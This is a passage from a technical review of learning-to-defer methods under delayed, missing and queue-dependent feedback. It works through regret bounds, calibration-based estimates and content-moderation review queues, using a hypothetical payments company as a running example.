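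| Joint model, half of reports in | A wrong shape for the risk or the delay | 0.63 if the delay curve is known, otherwise more | 30 days |

After five days, the standard error is more than two thirds of the rate, so the company has a recent figure but can hardly use it to tell a good analyst from a bad one.

### Counting a pending case by its probabilities

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) presents an estimate that includes each case as soon as the model decides it. The method keeps a running confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each answer coincided with each outcome. A pending case enters the table as fractions. If the model approves a payment with a 2% probability of fraud, the payment adds 0.02 to the missed frauds and 0.98 to the correct approvals. When the outcome arrives, the algorithm replaces those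 fractions with the real result. Older cases gradually lose weight or drop out of a fixed window.

The probabilities must be calibrated, which means that about 2% of the payments rated at 2% turn out to be fraudulent. The algorithm learns this calibration from cases whose outcomes have arrived. Prati and de Faria show that the remaining error in the table is the sum, over all cases without an outcome, of

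weight × (actual outcome − estimated probability) × model's answer

This is zero on average if the probabilities are calibrated and if, among cases with the same score and answer, those with an outcome do not differ from those without one.

Fraud reports break the second condition because they settle frauds early, while honest payments stay pending for 13 weeks. The method fixes each probability on the day of the decision and doesn't lower it as time passes without a complaint. For 1,000 approvals with 10 reports, it would count 10 + 990 × 0.02 frauds, or about 3% instead of 2%. Replacing the 2% with 1.01%, the joint model's probability for a payment with no report after 30 days, brings the total back to 20 frauds. The calibration also has to use payments old enough that all of them have settled, because the only recent payments with known outcomes are frauds.

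In their main tests, Prati and de Faria combined delay with selective labels. Approved cases always received an outcome, but flagged cases received one only if a random audit of 10% picked them. They measured recall (the share of harmful cases that the model flagged), precision (the share of flagged cases that were harmful) and specificity (the share of harmless cases that the model approved). One dataset contained 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, and another contained records of network traffic, about half of them attacks. They used real labels but simulated the delays and audits.

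| Bias in percentage points, outcomes only → with pending cases | Card fraud, no delay | Card fraud, random delay | Network attacks, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | −43 → −1 | −42 → −14 | −25 → −0.4 |
| Specificity | +22 → 0 | +18 → −0.1 | +3 → −7 |
| Precision | 0 → −0.1 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −9 |

The method corrected almost all of the error in recall for network attacks, and for card fraud when there was no delay. With delay, a third of the recall error for card fraud remained. Prati and de Faria call the correction of precision and specificity partial, but on the network data it moved both further from their true values. Precision depends only on flagged cases, and the random audit had already sampled those fairly, so the estimated probabilities could only add error. In one run that Prati and de Faria examined, these probabilities averaged 86% for the flagged cases without an outcome,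 although 96% of those cases were attacks. The half point lost on precision for card fraud is also large relative to the true precision, which was only about 0.7%.

Simulated data made it possible to separate the effect of delay from that of missing labels. When every outcome eventually arrived, but took about 60 steps for positive cases and 5 for negative ones, the uncorrected recall was off by 0.3 points, and the correction increased the error to 5.5 points. When audits limited the labels and there was no delay, the correction reduced the error from 43 points to about 1. Dividing by the known audit probability reduced it to 3 points, but the results varied more than five times as much from run to run.

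Poor calibration can make the method's estimates badly wrong. In the card data, Prati and de Faria first used the model's raw scores in place of the missing outcomes. They estimated an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.95, when the true value was 0.01. A model gives high fraud scores to the payments it flags, so treating those scores as outcomes makes its decisions look correct.

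### When the answer comes from an expert

All the answers in those tests came from models, and the method relies on that. A model's answer depends only on the recorded details of the case, so it adds no information about whether the case is fraud once those details are known. An analyst who phones the customer learns things that aren't in the record, so her answer does add information.

In the earlier example of payments to new delivery addresses, 50 out of 200 were fraudulent, but the analysts made phone calls and approved 155 payments, of which only 5 were fraudulent. A fraud model that is well calibrated for all 200 payments would give each a 25% probability of fraud. If the company used this figure for the pending approvals, it would estimate that the analysts had missed about 39 frauds instead of 5, ignoring the skill that is the reason the system defers to them.

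The probability for a pending case therefore has to depend on the expert's answer as well as on the case. When an analyst approves a payment, the company has to estimate the chance of fraud given the recorded details and her approval, using her settled approvals. Few analysts have missed enough frauds to support separate estimates for many kinds of payment. A joint model of the whole team, like the one in DeCCaF, could pool data across analysts.

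An estimate based on an expert's settled approvals is reliable only if her error rate has not changed since. Suppose it has risen from 2% to 4%, so that 40 of her 1,000 approvals are fraudulent, and 20 of those frauds have been reported by day 30. Assigning each of the other 980 payments the old 1.01% probability of fraud gives a total of about 30 frauds, or 3%, which captures only half of the increase. Dividing the 20 reports by 0.5, the share of frauds reported by day 30, gives the correct 4%, but this estimate is about twice as noisy.

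Delays can also depend on the expert's answer, as they do in breast screening, where false alarms are discovered sooner than missed cancers. If a hospital used a single delay curve for all of a radiologist's errors, the curve would mostly reflect the false alarms, and the hospital would treat a lack of known missed cancers after a year as nearly final. The company or hospital therefore needs a separate curve for each kind of error, and perhaps for each kind of case, since cardholders may, for example, notice a fraudulent hotel booking later than a fraudulent purchase.

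### Five reports instead of ten

Suppose that the next month the analyst again approves 1,000 payments, but only 5 fraud reports arrive by day 30. She may have missed 10 frauds instead of 20, with half reported by day 30 as usual. Or she may have missed 20 again, but reporting slowed and only 25% were reported by then. The drop could also be due to chance, since an analyst who averages 10 reports by day 30 will get 5 or fewer about 7% of the time.

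The count doesn't show whether the work improved or reporting slowed. In the likelihood that Vernade and colleagues derive, the error rate is multiplied by the share of outcomes that have arrived. Here that product is 0.5% under both explanations (1% × 50% for better work, 2% × 25% for slower reporting), so the data are equally likely under either. A company that divides by the usual 50% will report an error rate of 1% whether or not it is true. Counting pending payments at the old 1.01% gives 1.5%, which is wrong under both explanations.

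A joint model also uses the dates of the reports, but these hardly help. With exponential delays, the reports that arrive within 30 days take 13.3 days on average at the usual speed and 14.3 days at the slower one, while the average of only five such delays varies by nearly four days through chance alone. If one bank holds back half of its reports until the second month, the dates of the early ones don't change. A joint model will still produce an error rate, but the assumed shape of the delay curve will determine it. Delays do change over time in advertising, where Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, list such changes among the difficulties of their task.

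Waiting longer helps if a bank is only holding back a batch of reports, because the missing reports will then arrive together. It helps less if all delays have become longer. Under the same exponential curves, the company can expect 7.5 reports by day 60 if she improved and 8.75 if reporting slowed. By the end of week 13, it can expect 8.8 and 11.6, a difference that random variation could still hide. With delays that long, a company that waited 13 weeks would also record about 40% of the frauds as honest payments.

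The company can learn more by checking some of the open cases itself. The 995 payments without a report include 5 frauds if she improved and 15 if reporting slowed. If the company phones the cardholders for 400 of these payments, chosen at random, it can expect to find about 2 frauds in the first case and about 6 in the second. Prati and de Faria note that outcomes from a random audit represent all cases fairly, but the sample is smaller. The choice has to be random because checking only the most suspicious payments would again produce a selected group.

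It can also measure the speed of reporting. If its own investigators have already confirmed some frauds from the same month, it can check what share of them the banks had reported by day 30. A share close to 25% would suggest slower reporting, provided that banks don't treat these frauds differently from the rest. It can also compare her with her colleagues. If fraud reports halved that month for the payments they approved too, the drop in hers probably wasn't caused by an improvement in her own decisions, but it could reflect a general fall in fraud rather than slower reporting.

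The company may not need to know how fast reports arrive to compare two analysts. Suppose the analyst's colleague also approved 1,000 comparable payments at the same time, and 10 of his have been reported as fraud so far, compared with 5 of hers. If reports on both analysts' payments arrive at the same speed, the best estimate is that she misses half as many frauds as he does, whatever that speed is. But the amount her reviews save compared with his does depend on the speed. At the usual speed, she missed 10 frauds and he missed 20, so at $100 per fraud her reviews save $1 more per payment than his. At the slower speed, they missed 20 and 40, and her reviews save $2 more. If her review costs $1.50 more than his, the company should pay for it only if reporting has slowed.

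## Choosing between model and expert with delayed feedback

The payments company must send each contested payment to either the model or the analyst while it waits for outcomes, and it makes 1,300 of these choices before the first outcome arrives. The theory of bandits with delayed feedback gives upper bounds on how many extra errors the delay causes, along with algorithms that keep the number low.

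### Deferral as a bandit problem

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes the general set-up. In each round, the learner may see some details of a case, then picks an option and incurs a loss it can't yet observe. The feedback arrives some rounds later, with a timestamp that links it to the decision. Several outcomes can arrive in the same round, and the outcome of a recent decision may arrive before that of an older one.

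The learner chooses either the model or one of the experts. The loss is 1 for an error, plus the fee if the learner asked an expert. The theory measures delay in rounds, so 13 weeks at 100 payments a week is a delay of 1,300 rounds. It also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the learner's choices. A backlog in the review queue violates this assumption, because the learner makes it longer by deferring more.

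The bounds use the following symbols:

- T is the number of cases, 5,200 in the company's first year.
- K is the number of options, here 2.
- Δ_i is the gap of option i, meaning its expected loss minus that of the best option. Ignoring the fee, the model's gap is 0.04 and the analyst's is 0.
- σ_max is the largest number of cases pending at the same time, here 1,300.
- D is the total delay, the sum of the delays of all T cases.

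Review fees reduce the analyst's advantage over the model. If a review costs $3 and an error costs $100, the advantage shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1, and a wrong choice between the two while outcomes are pending costs a quarter as much.

### When accuracy is stable

Suppose first that the model stays at 88%, the analyst stays at 92%, and each week's payments are a random draw from the same mix. Joulani and colleagues take any bandit algorithm that needs immediate feedback, which they call the base algorithm, and put it inside a program that keeps a queue of unused outcomes for each option. The program works as follows:

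1. The base algorithm names the option to try next.
2. If that option's queue contains an outcome, the program passes it to the base algorithm as if it had just happened, and the base algorithm names its next option. This step uses no new payment.
3. If the queue is empty, the program sends real payments to that option until an outcome for it arrives.
4. Every outcome that arrives joins the queue of the option that produced it.

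If the base algorithm starts with the model, the program sends the model about 1,300 payments before the first outcome arrives. If the base algorithm then chooses the analyst, her queue is also empty, so she gets the next 1,300. Meanwhile, the outcomes of the model's payments collect in the model's queue. After half a year, the base algorithm can work through hundreds of them at once.

The base algorithm runs as it would without delay, because in a stable world one outcome of the model is as good as another. The extra regret comes only from payments that the program sent to an option while it waited. For each option, the number of such payments can't exceed the largest number of that option's cases pending at once, G_i. This gives the bound

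expected regret ≤ regret of the base algorithm without delay + sum over all options of Δ_i × expected G_i

For the company, the last term is 0.04 × 1,300, or about 52 extra errors from using the worse option until the first outcomes arrive. The analyst's pending cases add none, because her gap is zero. The company makes these 52 errors only once, however long it operates.

Joulani and colleagues also show that if delays are random with a finite average, the largest number of outcomes pending at once stays fairly close to that average, even if individual delays can be extremely long. With an average delay of 600 cases, the expected maximum over 5,200 cases is at most about 760. This doesn't help the company much, because most payments are honest, and honest payments settle only when the waiting period ends.

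The first part of the bound depends on the base algorithm. UCB1, a standard choice, picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average so far plus a margin that shrinks as outcomes come in. For a version of UCB1 that simply uses whatever outcomes have arrived, Joulani and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most

sum over the worse options of (8 log T / Δ_i + 3.5 Δ_i) + sum over all options of Δ_i × expected G_i

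Because the logarithm grows slowly, the average regret per case tends to zero. But for the company's first year, the first sum is about 1,700 errors, while following the model all year would cause only 208. The guaranteed total falls below that policy's total only after about 56,000 payments, or nearly 11 years.

The company should be able to learn much faster than in this worst case. With about 450 outcomes each from the model and the analyst, a 4-point gap between them is already twice its standard error. The company decides 900 payments in nine weeks, which is less time than it spends waiting for the outcomes.

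### Testing all the options at once

Trying options one at a time becomes very slow with a larger team. With a model and nine analysts, a base algorithm that tries each option once would have to wait 13 weeks ten times, or two and a half years in total, before it had an outcome for every option. If nine of the ten options trail the best one by 4 points, the delay term could reach 9 × 52 = 468 errors.

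In *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) proved that UCB can suffer from this problem and that another classic method, successive elimination, avoids it. Successive elimination gives all remaining options equal numbers of cases and drops an option once the outcomes show that another is better. With this method, all ten options have outcomes after 13 weeks, by which time the nine worse ones have handled 1,170 payments and made about 47 extra errors. In simulations with 20 options and a fixed delay, successive elimination began to outperform UCB when the delay reached about 200 rounds.

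With only the model and one analyst, splitting the first 1,300 payments equally between them halves the extra errors caused by the delay, from 52 to 26. A learner without prior knowledge can't guarantee fewer. If it sends a share s of these payments to the model, it makes 52s extra errors if the analyst is better by 4 percentage points, and 52(1 − s) if the model is better by the same margin. At least one of these numbers is always 26 or more.

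Deferral has an advantage that these bounds ignore, because the outcome of a deferred payment tests both the model and the analyst. If the company defers every payment for the first 13 weeks, the outcomes will show how accurate each of them was. The delay causes no extra errors, since the analyst is in fact more accurate, but the company pays for 1,300 reviews. If it starts with the model, it learns nothing about the analyst. This favours starting with the analyst if the company can afford the reviews and she has time for them.

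### When losses can follow any pattern

The other branch of the theory doesn't assume that accuracy is stable. An adversary fixes the loss of every option on every case in advance, in any order, and the benchmark is the best single option in hindsight. The queues no longer work, because an outcome from January can't be used in place of one from June.

For this setting, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the base algorithm. After a copy decides a case, it takes no new cases until the outcome arrives. The next case goes to a free copy, or to a new one if none is free. Each copy then works as if there were no delay, but the number of copies can reach σ_max + 1. The company would need 1,301 copies, each deciding about four payments a year. If the base algorithm has regret of order √(KT), the copies together have regret of order √(KT(σ_max + 1)), so the delay multiplies the regret by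 √(σ_max + 1) instead of adding a separate term.

The same construction can also wrap the deferral algorithm of Dang and colleagues, whose regret is of order T^(2/3) when outcomes are immediate. If their conditions hold for each copy's share of the cases, and if the delays don't depend on the learner's choices, the regret becomes (σ_max + 1)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For the company, that is about 11 times the regret without delay.

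Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, obtained a better bound with a single learner. Their algorithm gives each option a weight and picks options at random in proportion to the weights. When a loss arrives, it corrects for the probability of the choice, as the algorithm of Dang and colleagues does, and reduces the option's weight accordingly. It moves the weights in small steps, since many of the losses that would affect them are still on their way. The regret is of order

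√((KT + D) log K)

or, ignoring logarithms, √(KT) + √D. Each of the company's 5,200 payments has a delay of 1,300, so D is 6.76 million and √D is 2,600. In comparison, √(KT) is only about 100.

A bound of 2,600 errors on 5,200 payments gives very little information, because the worse option makes only 208 more errors in a year than the better one. With the theorem's constants included, the bound exceeds 5,200, the total number of payments.

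The figure is so high because the adversary can exploit the delay. Joulani and colleagues describe a construction by Weinberger and Ordentlich in which the losses change only once per delay period. Suppose a coin toss every 13 weeks decides whether the model or the analyst will be right on all payments until the next toss. The learner finds out which one only after the period has ended. A year contains only four such periods, so chance alone will often make one option clearly better than the other. The typical imbalance is of order √4 = 2 periods, or 2,600 payments.

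Handling more payments per quarter doesn't reduce √D as a share of all payments, because the number of pending cases grows in proportion. Operating for longer does, but slowly. It would take 625 delay periods, or about 156 years, for √D to fall to 4% of all payments. The company's real risk is well below this bound because no analyst alternates between perfect and useless every quarter, though it may exceed the 26 or 52 errors for perfectly stable conditions.

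### Skipping very late feedback

A few very long delays can dominate the total delay, D. Suppose 5,150 of the year's payments settle within a day, a delay of 20 payments, but 50 payments from January remain in dispute until December, a delay of about 5,000 payments. The 50 disputes account for 250,000 of the total delay of 353,000, and √D is about 594.

Thune and colleagues therefore let the algorithm ignore any outcome whose delay reaches a threshold. An ignored case costs at most one error, so its effect on the bound no longer depends on how late the outcome is. If S is the set of ignored cases and D_rest is the total delay of the others, the delay part of the bound becomes, up to logarithms,

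|S| + √D_rest

In the example, this is 50 + 321, or about 371, instead of 594. It doesn't help the payments company, where every outcome takes 13 weeks to arrive.

To choose the threshold, the algorithm needs either T and D or the length of each delay before it acts. Thune and colleagues argue that knowing delays in advance is realistic when a laboratory knows its backlog or medical annotators have a fixed work schedule. But a fraud team can't know when a cardholder will complain. Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022) report in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* that a method from 2020 removed this requirement by using the number of pending cases, which every company knows. They also proved that, up to constant factors, no algorithm can improve on the bound achieved by the best choice of skipped cases.

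Skipping late outcomes can be harmful if they differ from the early ones. A fraud team that ignored outcomes arriving after six weeks would keep the early fraud reports and discard every honest payment. The bound accounts for this by counting each ignored case as a full error, so it guarantees almost nothing when most cases are ignored.

### Algorithms for both situations

A company usually doesn't know whether the accuracy of its model and experts will stay stable. An algorithm designed for stable accuracy can fail badly if accuracy changes, while one designed for adversarial changes is needlessly cautious if accuracy is stable. Masoudian and colleagues presented an algorithm with guarantees for both cases, but it requires knowing the maximum delay d_max in advance, and the delay term in its guarantee for the stable case is large.

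In *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) reduced that term to σ_max times the average gap. Their algorithm begins with a form of successive elimination. It still sends some cases to eliminated options to check whether they have improved, and keeps halving the probability of doing so while they still look bad. If the losses no longer look like draws from a fixed distribution, it switches permanently to an algorithm designed for adversarial losses.

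The table leaves out constant factors. It also leaves out the part of each bound that would exist without delay, except in Joulani and colleagues' bound for arbitrary losses, where that part can't be separated from the effect of delay.

| Result | Stable accuracy | For the company | Arbitrary losses | For the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joulani and colleagues, two separate methods | σ_max × sum of gaps | 52 | √(KTσ_max) | 3,700 |
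| Masoudian and colleagues | σ_max × sum of 1/(Δ_i log K) + d_max K^(1/3) log K | 48,000 | √(D log K) + d_max K^(1/3) log K | 3,300 |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | σ_max × average gap | 26 | √D | 2,600 |

The improvement from 48,000 to 26 reflects three years of progress in analyzing the stable case, but it concerns long runs. One of the tests that trigger the switch in the 2025 algorithm requires the estimated regret to exceed 272√(KT log T) + 10σ_max log K. For the company's first year, that threshold is about 90,000 errors, but there are only 5,200 payments, so the test could never trigger. Another test compares two estimates of each option's average loss, but it also has to wait 13 weeks for its data. A deferral system should therefore keep sending some cases to experts it has stopped using, as Alves and colleagues also recommend.

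### Delays that depend on the outcome

The queue method of Joulani and colleagues assumes that delays are independent of outcomes. If they are, the outcomes that arrive first are a random sample of all outcomes, and reordering them changes nothing. But delays in fraud reports and cancer diagnoses do depend on the outcome. Suppose an analyst misses fewer frauds than the model, but cardholders notice the ones she misses within two weeks and need ten weeks to notice the ones the model misses. The early outcomes will then make the analyst look worse than the model.

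Lancewicki and colleagues gave the first algorithm for the general form of this problem. In one of their simulations with three options, they delayed the successes of the best option and the failures of the other two by 5,000 rounds. Ordinary successive elimination permanently dropped the best option, so its regret grew in proportion to time. UCB favoured the worse options early on and never made up for the loss.

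They calculate two estimates for each option. The optimistic one counts every missing outcome as a success, the pessimistic one counts it as a failure, and both include a margin for chance. The algorithm eliminates an option only if its optimistic estimate is below another option's pessimistic one. The delay then adds regret of order log K times the time nearly all outcomes take to arrive. For a gap of 4 points, "nearly all" means 99%, because the missing share has to fall to a quarter of the gap.

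This caution leads to many extra errors at the payments company. If the company splits its payments equally between the model and the analyst, then, leaving aside chance variation, each always has 650 pending cases. The analyst's pessimistic estimate rises above the model's optimistic one only when 4% of the model's settled cases exceeds 650. That happens after 16,900 payments each, or six and a half years in total, by which time the model has made 676 more errors than the analyst would have. With independent delays, the corresponding figure was 26 extra errors.

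The company can avoid most of these errors if it stores the date of each decision. In the model of Lancewicki and colleagues, outcomes arrive without these dates, so the learner can't separate old cases from new ones. With the dates, the company can count only payments older than 13 weeks. All of these have settled, whatever their outcome, so the order of arrival no longer matters and the number of errors falls back to about 26. The company does have to ignore early fraud reports until the rest of the payments from the same week have settled.

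Dates don't help if some outcomes can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that some loss is then unavoidable. They construct two situations in which different options are best but the early outcomes look exactly the same, so no algorithm can tell the situations apart until the delayed outcomes arrive. If the gap between the options is 4 points, delaying 8% of the outcomes is enough.

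### Outcomes that never arrive

If outcomes go missing at random, regardless of the decision and the result, the learner only needs more cases. Lancewicki and colleagues show that when only a share p of outcomes ever arrives, the logarithmic part of the regret grows by a factor of 1/p, so learning from a quarter of the outcomes takes about four times as long.

Delayed feedback is a much worse problem when the outcome itself affects whether it is reported. Manegueu and Vernade (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, study the advertising problem, in which only purchases produce a report. They point out that an option that always succeeds but whose reports never arrive looks the same as one that always fails. Their algorithm therefore needs advance information about how long the delays can get. The same ambiguity arises in fraud detection, where an analyst who misses no frauds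 looks the same as one whose missed frauds nobody ever reports.

A few missing outcomes can make learning impossible. Han (2026) proves this in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, with a construction that fits the company's figures. Suppose the model and the analyst each have 88 confirmed correct answers, 8 confirmed errors and 4 outcomes that never arrive per 100 payments. The analyst is better by 4 points if she was right on her 4 and the model was wrong on its 4, and worse by 4 points if the reverse is true. The data are the same in both cases, so a learner can't tell which of the two is better. If it splits the payments equally, it makes 2 more errors per 100 payments than the better one would, or 104 a year, for as long as it runs. No algorithm can guarantee fewer in both cases.

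Han's own algorithm counts every missing outcome as a correct answer and splits the cases evenly among the options that are close to the best. It learns successfully if, after some finite wait, the unreported errors of each worse option amount to less than its gap to the best option. The model makes 12 errors per 100 payments, 4 more than the analyst, so more than 8 of the 12 must be reported within that wait. Correct answers never have to be confirmed, and the best option's errors don't have to be reported either. This suits approved payments, where only errors lead to complaints.

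The algorithm doesn't suit declined payments, because errors in declining them are never discovered. Of the three analysts in the earlier example, the one who declined everything made 88 unrecorded errors per 100 payments and 72 more total errors than the lenient one. The strict one made 23 unrecorded errors and 12 more total errors than the lenient one. Both violate Han's condition. If the company counted missing outcomes as correct, the lenient analyst would score 91%, the strict one 95% and the one who declines everything 100%. The algorithm would then select the worst of the three, as would a rule based on recorded errors.

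Han also tested the algorithm on four classifiers of handwritten digits, with simulated reporting. In one test, every error of the best classifier was reported but only 5% of its correct answers were. An average of the reported outcomes put its accuracy at 66.1% in the long run, although its true accuracy was about 97.5%. In general, if a classifier is right with probability μ and only a share p of its correct answers is confirmed, the average of the reports approaches

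pμ / (1 − μ + pμ)

When the two best classifiers were both affected, a learner that relied on these averages had 133% to 168% of the regret of choosing at random after about 65,000 rounds, compared with 19% for Han's algorithm. When reporting didn't distort the long-run averages, however, the learner that relied on them did much better than Han's algorithm, with 6% to 15% of the regret of random choice after about 16,000 rounds, compared with about 40%. A company should therefore find out how its outcomes go missing before choosing Han's algorithm.

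### When accuracy varies by case

The calculations so far use one average accuracy for the model and one for the analyst, which ignores the main reason to defer, that the analyst is better on some kinds of payment. In the example, the model is better by 5 points on routine payments and the analyst by 17.5 points on unusual ones. Joulani and colleagues suggest running the method separately for each kind of case if there are only a few kinds. The company then has 780 routine and 520 unusual payments pending. If it uses the worse option for both kinds until the first outcomes arrive, it makes 780 × 0.05 + 520 × 0.175 = 130 extra errors, compared with 52 under a single average. The regret is higher because it is now measured against a better benchmark, which sends each kind of payment to whichever of the two is more accurate on it.

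Having more kinds of case slows learning, though it doesn't increase the total number pending. With 50 equally common kinds, the company sees 104 payments of each kind per year. For each kind, collecting 450 outcomes each for the model and the analyst would take more than eight years. The company needs a way to apply what it learns from one kind of case, or one analyst, to others.

Linear bandits are the simplest model of such sharing. Each option has n known numbers, and its expected loss is a sum of them with unknown weights, so an outcome for one option also helps estimate the expected losses of the others. For analysts, the numbers might represent years of experience and the industries they know. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) shows that if delays don't depend on the losses, the regret is of order √(nT log(KT)) plus the average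 delay of the slowest option. The delay again adds to the regret only once, and the amount it adds doesn't grow with n.

If delays do depend on the losses, the delay term grows by a factor of √n, up to logarithms. A missing outcome for one analyst raises the estimates for some of the others and lowers them for the rest. The algorithm therefore chooses in advance which cases to use for the estimates and waits until almost all of their outcomes have arrived. It then fills in the missing outcomes twice for each option, once in the option's favour and once against it. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the factor of √n is unavoidable in general, but with an average delay of 1,300 their proof requires about 420 descriptive numbers and more than 5,000 options. A company with a model and nine analysts can avoid the factor by estimating each option's accuracy separately.

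Linear bandits describe only the options, which stay the same each round, while a deferral system faces a new case each time. Schlisselberg and colleagues leave open whether outcome-dependent delays hurt performance as much when the details of the case also change. They also note that nobody has studied outcome-dependent delays set by an adversary, even for ordinary bandits.

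## When the human review queue causes the delay

In the theory of delayed feedback, outcomes are late for reasons the deferral rule doesn't affect. A cardholder, for example, takes just as long to notice a strange charge whether the payments company deferred ten payments that week or a hundred. But a deferred case may also have to wait for a reviewer, and that wait depends on the deferral rule, because each case it defers lengthens the queue and delays feedback on the cases behind it.

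Suppose the company's analyst can review 50 payments a week and the rule defers 60. After 13 weeks, 130 payments are waiting, so a newly deferred one waits 2.6 weeks for her verdict. If she approves it, the fraud report can take another 13 weeks to arrive. She would still complete only 50 reviews a week if the rule deferred 90 payments, so deferring more than she can review delays feedback without producing more of it.

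Waits get long even before the expert reaches capacity. In a simple queue, one case arrives per round, the rule defers it with probability p, and the expert finishes one waiting case per round with probability μ. The average wait is then (1 − μ) / (μ − p) rounds. If μ is 0.35, the average wait is about 4 rounds when the rule defers 20% of cases, 13 rounds at 30% and 65 rounds at 34%. Raising the deferral rate from 30% to 34% yields about 13% more reviews but makes the average wait five times as long.

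The bounds for external delay don't apply here because the learner can shorten the delay by deferring less, though it then collects less feedback. The problem arises wherever people serve as backup for an automated system. For example, *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a chatbot that passes tasks to a human agent when necessary.

### Deciding which posts people should see

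Social media platforms have far more posts than their reviewers can read. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month. Lykouris and Weng (2024) give these figures in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, which models deferral with a review queue. A 2025 version is titled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*.

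In their model, a post arrives in each period, and the algorithm sees only its type, which is a summary of features such as the words it contains. The algorithm makes three decisions:

- Classification: whether to keep the post on the platform or remove it.
- Admission: whether to put the post in the queue for human review, which amounts to deferral.
- Scheduling: which of the waiting posts the reviewers look at next.

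Each post has a true cost, positive if it is harmful and negative if it is benign. Keeping a harmful post or removing a benign one causes a loss in every period until a reviewer corrects the mistake or the post is too old for anyone to view it, so a later review prevents less of that loss.

Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds, keeping posts with a low expected cost, removing those with a high one, and sending everything in between to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng object that this doesn't account for how much posts of the same type differ. If all posts of one type have a cost close to zero, they fall between the thresholds, but reviewing them saves almost nothing. In another type, 70% of posts are harmful with a cost of 1 and 30% are benign with a cost of −1. The expected cost is 0.4, which may be high enough for automatic removal, but reviewers could prevent the average loss of 0.3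 per post that comes from removing them all. Fixed thresholds also don't account for how busy the reviewers are.

Lykouris and Weng propose an alternative algorithm called BACID. For each post, it calculates the loss the platform should expect over the post's lifetime if no one reviews it and the platform makes the better of the two automatic choices. BACID admits the post for review if this loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting, which is a proxy for the delay that one more post would cause. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how hard that type is to review.

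### Why optimism collects too few labels

BACID requires the expected losses for each type, which a platform can learn only from posts that people have reviewed. Bandit algorithms usually handle such uncertainty with optimism, as UCB1 does. Here, that means using the highest plausible estimate of how much loss a review would prevent, so that types with few reviews get more of them.

Suppose the reviews so far put the loss from keeping a certain type of post between 0.05 and 0.15, and the loss from removing it between 0.07 and 0.17. At the upper ends of both ranges, keeping the post is the better automatic choice and loses 0.15, so the optimistic estimate is that a review saves 0.15. Suppose this justifies a queue of up to three posts, while another type justifies a queue of up to ten and arrives faster than the reviewers can handle it. If both types are equally hard to review, the reviewers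 always take posts from the longer queue. The three posts keep waiting, no others of their type can join the queue, and the platform gets no new labels for them.

The two ranges overlap, so the platform still doesn't know whether to keep or remove such posts. If the true loss per period is 0.15 for keeping such a post and 0.07 for removing it, a platform that keeps them incurs an unnecessary loss of 0.08 per period on each one. The optimistic rule accounts for how much a review would reduce the loss on the current post, but not how much the resulting label would reduce losses on all later posts of that type. Lykouris and Weng call this kind of exploration myopic.

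Their learning algorithm, OLBACID, adds a separate label-driven queue for posts whose labels are valuable. When a post arrives, the algorithm uses the ranges to estimate how much the platform could lose through the wrong automatic choice, up to 0.08 in the example. If this exceeds a threshold, the post goes to the label-driven queue, and reviewers take it before any other post. That queue can hold only one post at a time, so collecting labels never uses up the reviewers' capacity. Lykouris and Weng point out that setting aside some reviewers just to label posts would instead waste those reviewers' time when the regular queue is overloaded.

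### What the algorithms guarantee

Lykouris and Weng measure average regret per period against a benchmark with the same average review capacity. The following bounds from the 2024 version omit constant factors and logarithms. K is the number of types, ℓ is the longest lifetime of a post in periods, and T is the number of periods.

| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| AI alone, or humans alone | at least ℓ |
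| BACID, expected losses known | √(Kℓ) |
| OLBACID, expected losses learned | √(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T |

For four types of post and a lifetime of 10,000 periods, BACID's bound is 200, compared with 10,000 for AI or humans alone. Learning adds a second term, which shrinks over time and falls to the size of the first after Kℓ periods, here 40,000. The first term never disappears. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy can do better than √ℓ, even when given the expected losses.

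If the types come from detailed features of the text, there may be a million of them, and learning would take 10 billion periods to reach that point. A third algorithm, COLBACID, therefore puts types that take about equally long to review into G groups. It also assumes that the losses depend linearly on d known features, so a label for one type helps to estimate the losses of others. Its average regret is of order

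√(Gℓ) + ℓ × (Δ + d√(G/T))

where Δ is the largest difference in review speed within a group. With 100 features and no differences in speed within groups, the learning term catches up with the first after about 100 million periods. Larger groups reduce G but increase Δ. Within a group, reviewers take posts in order of arrival, which limits how long a label can be delayed.

### The price of a place in the queue

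*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower problem in which a large language model answers questions and an expert reviews some of the answers. The algorithm learns only how far to trust the model's confidence. It doesn't change how the model answers or choose which waiting question comes next.

A system can measure a model's confidence by having it answer each question 20 times. The system takes the most common answer and uses the share of the 20 that agree with it as the confidence score. This gives 21 levels, including one for questions from which no answer can be extracted. The system starts without knowing how often the model is right at each level, and can estimate this only from reviewed questions, because accepted answers are never checked.

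The cost in each round is

holding cost × questions waiting + review cost if the system defers + error cost if it accepts a wrong answer

The holding cost continues to accrue after the last round until the experts have worked through the queue. In the tests by Saketos and colleagues, an error adds 1 to the total cost, a review adds 0.25, and each waiting question adds 0.03 per round.

If the system knew the model's accuracy at every level, it could calculate the best rule by working backwards from the last round. The rule compares the expected error cost of an answer with the full cost of deferring it, which includes the review and the expected increase in all future costs from having one more question in the queue. It defers if the model's accuracy at that level is below

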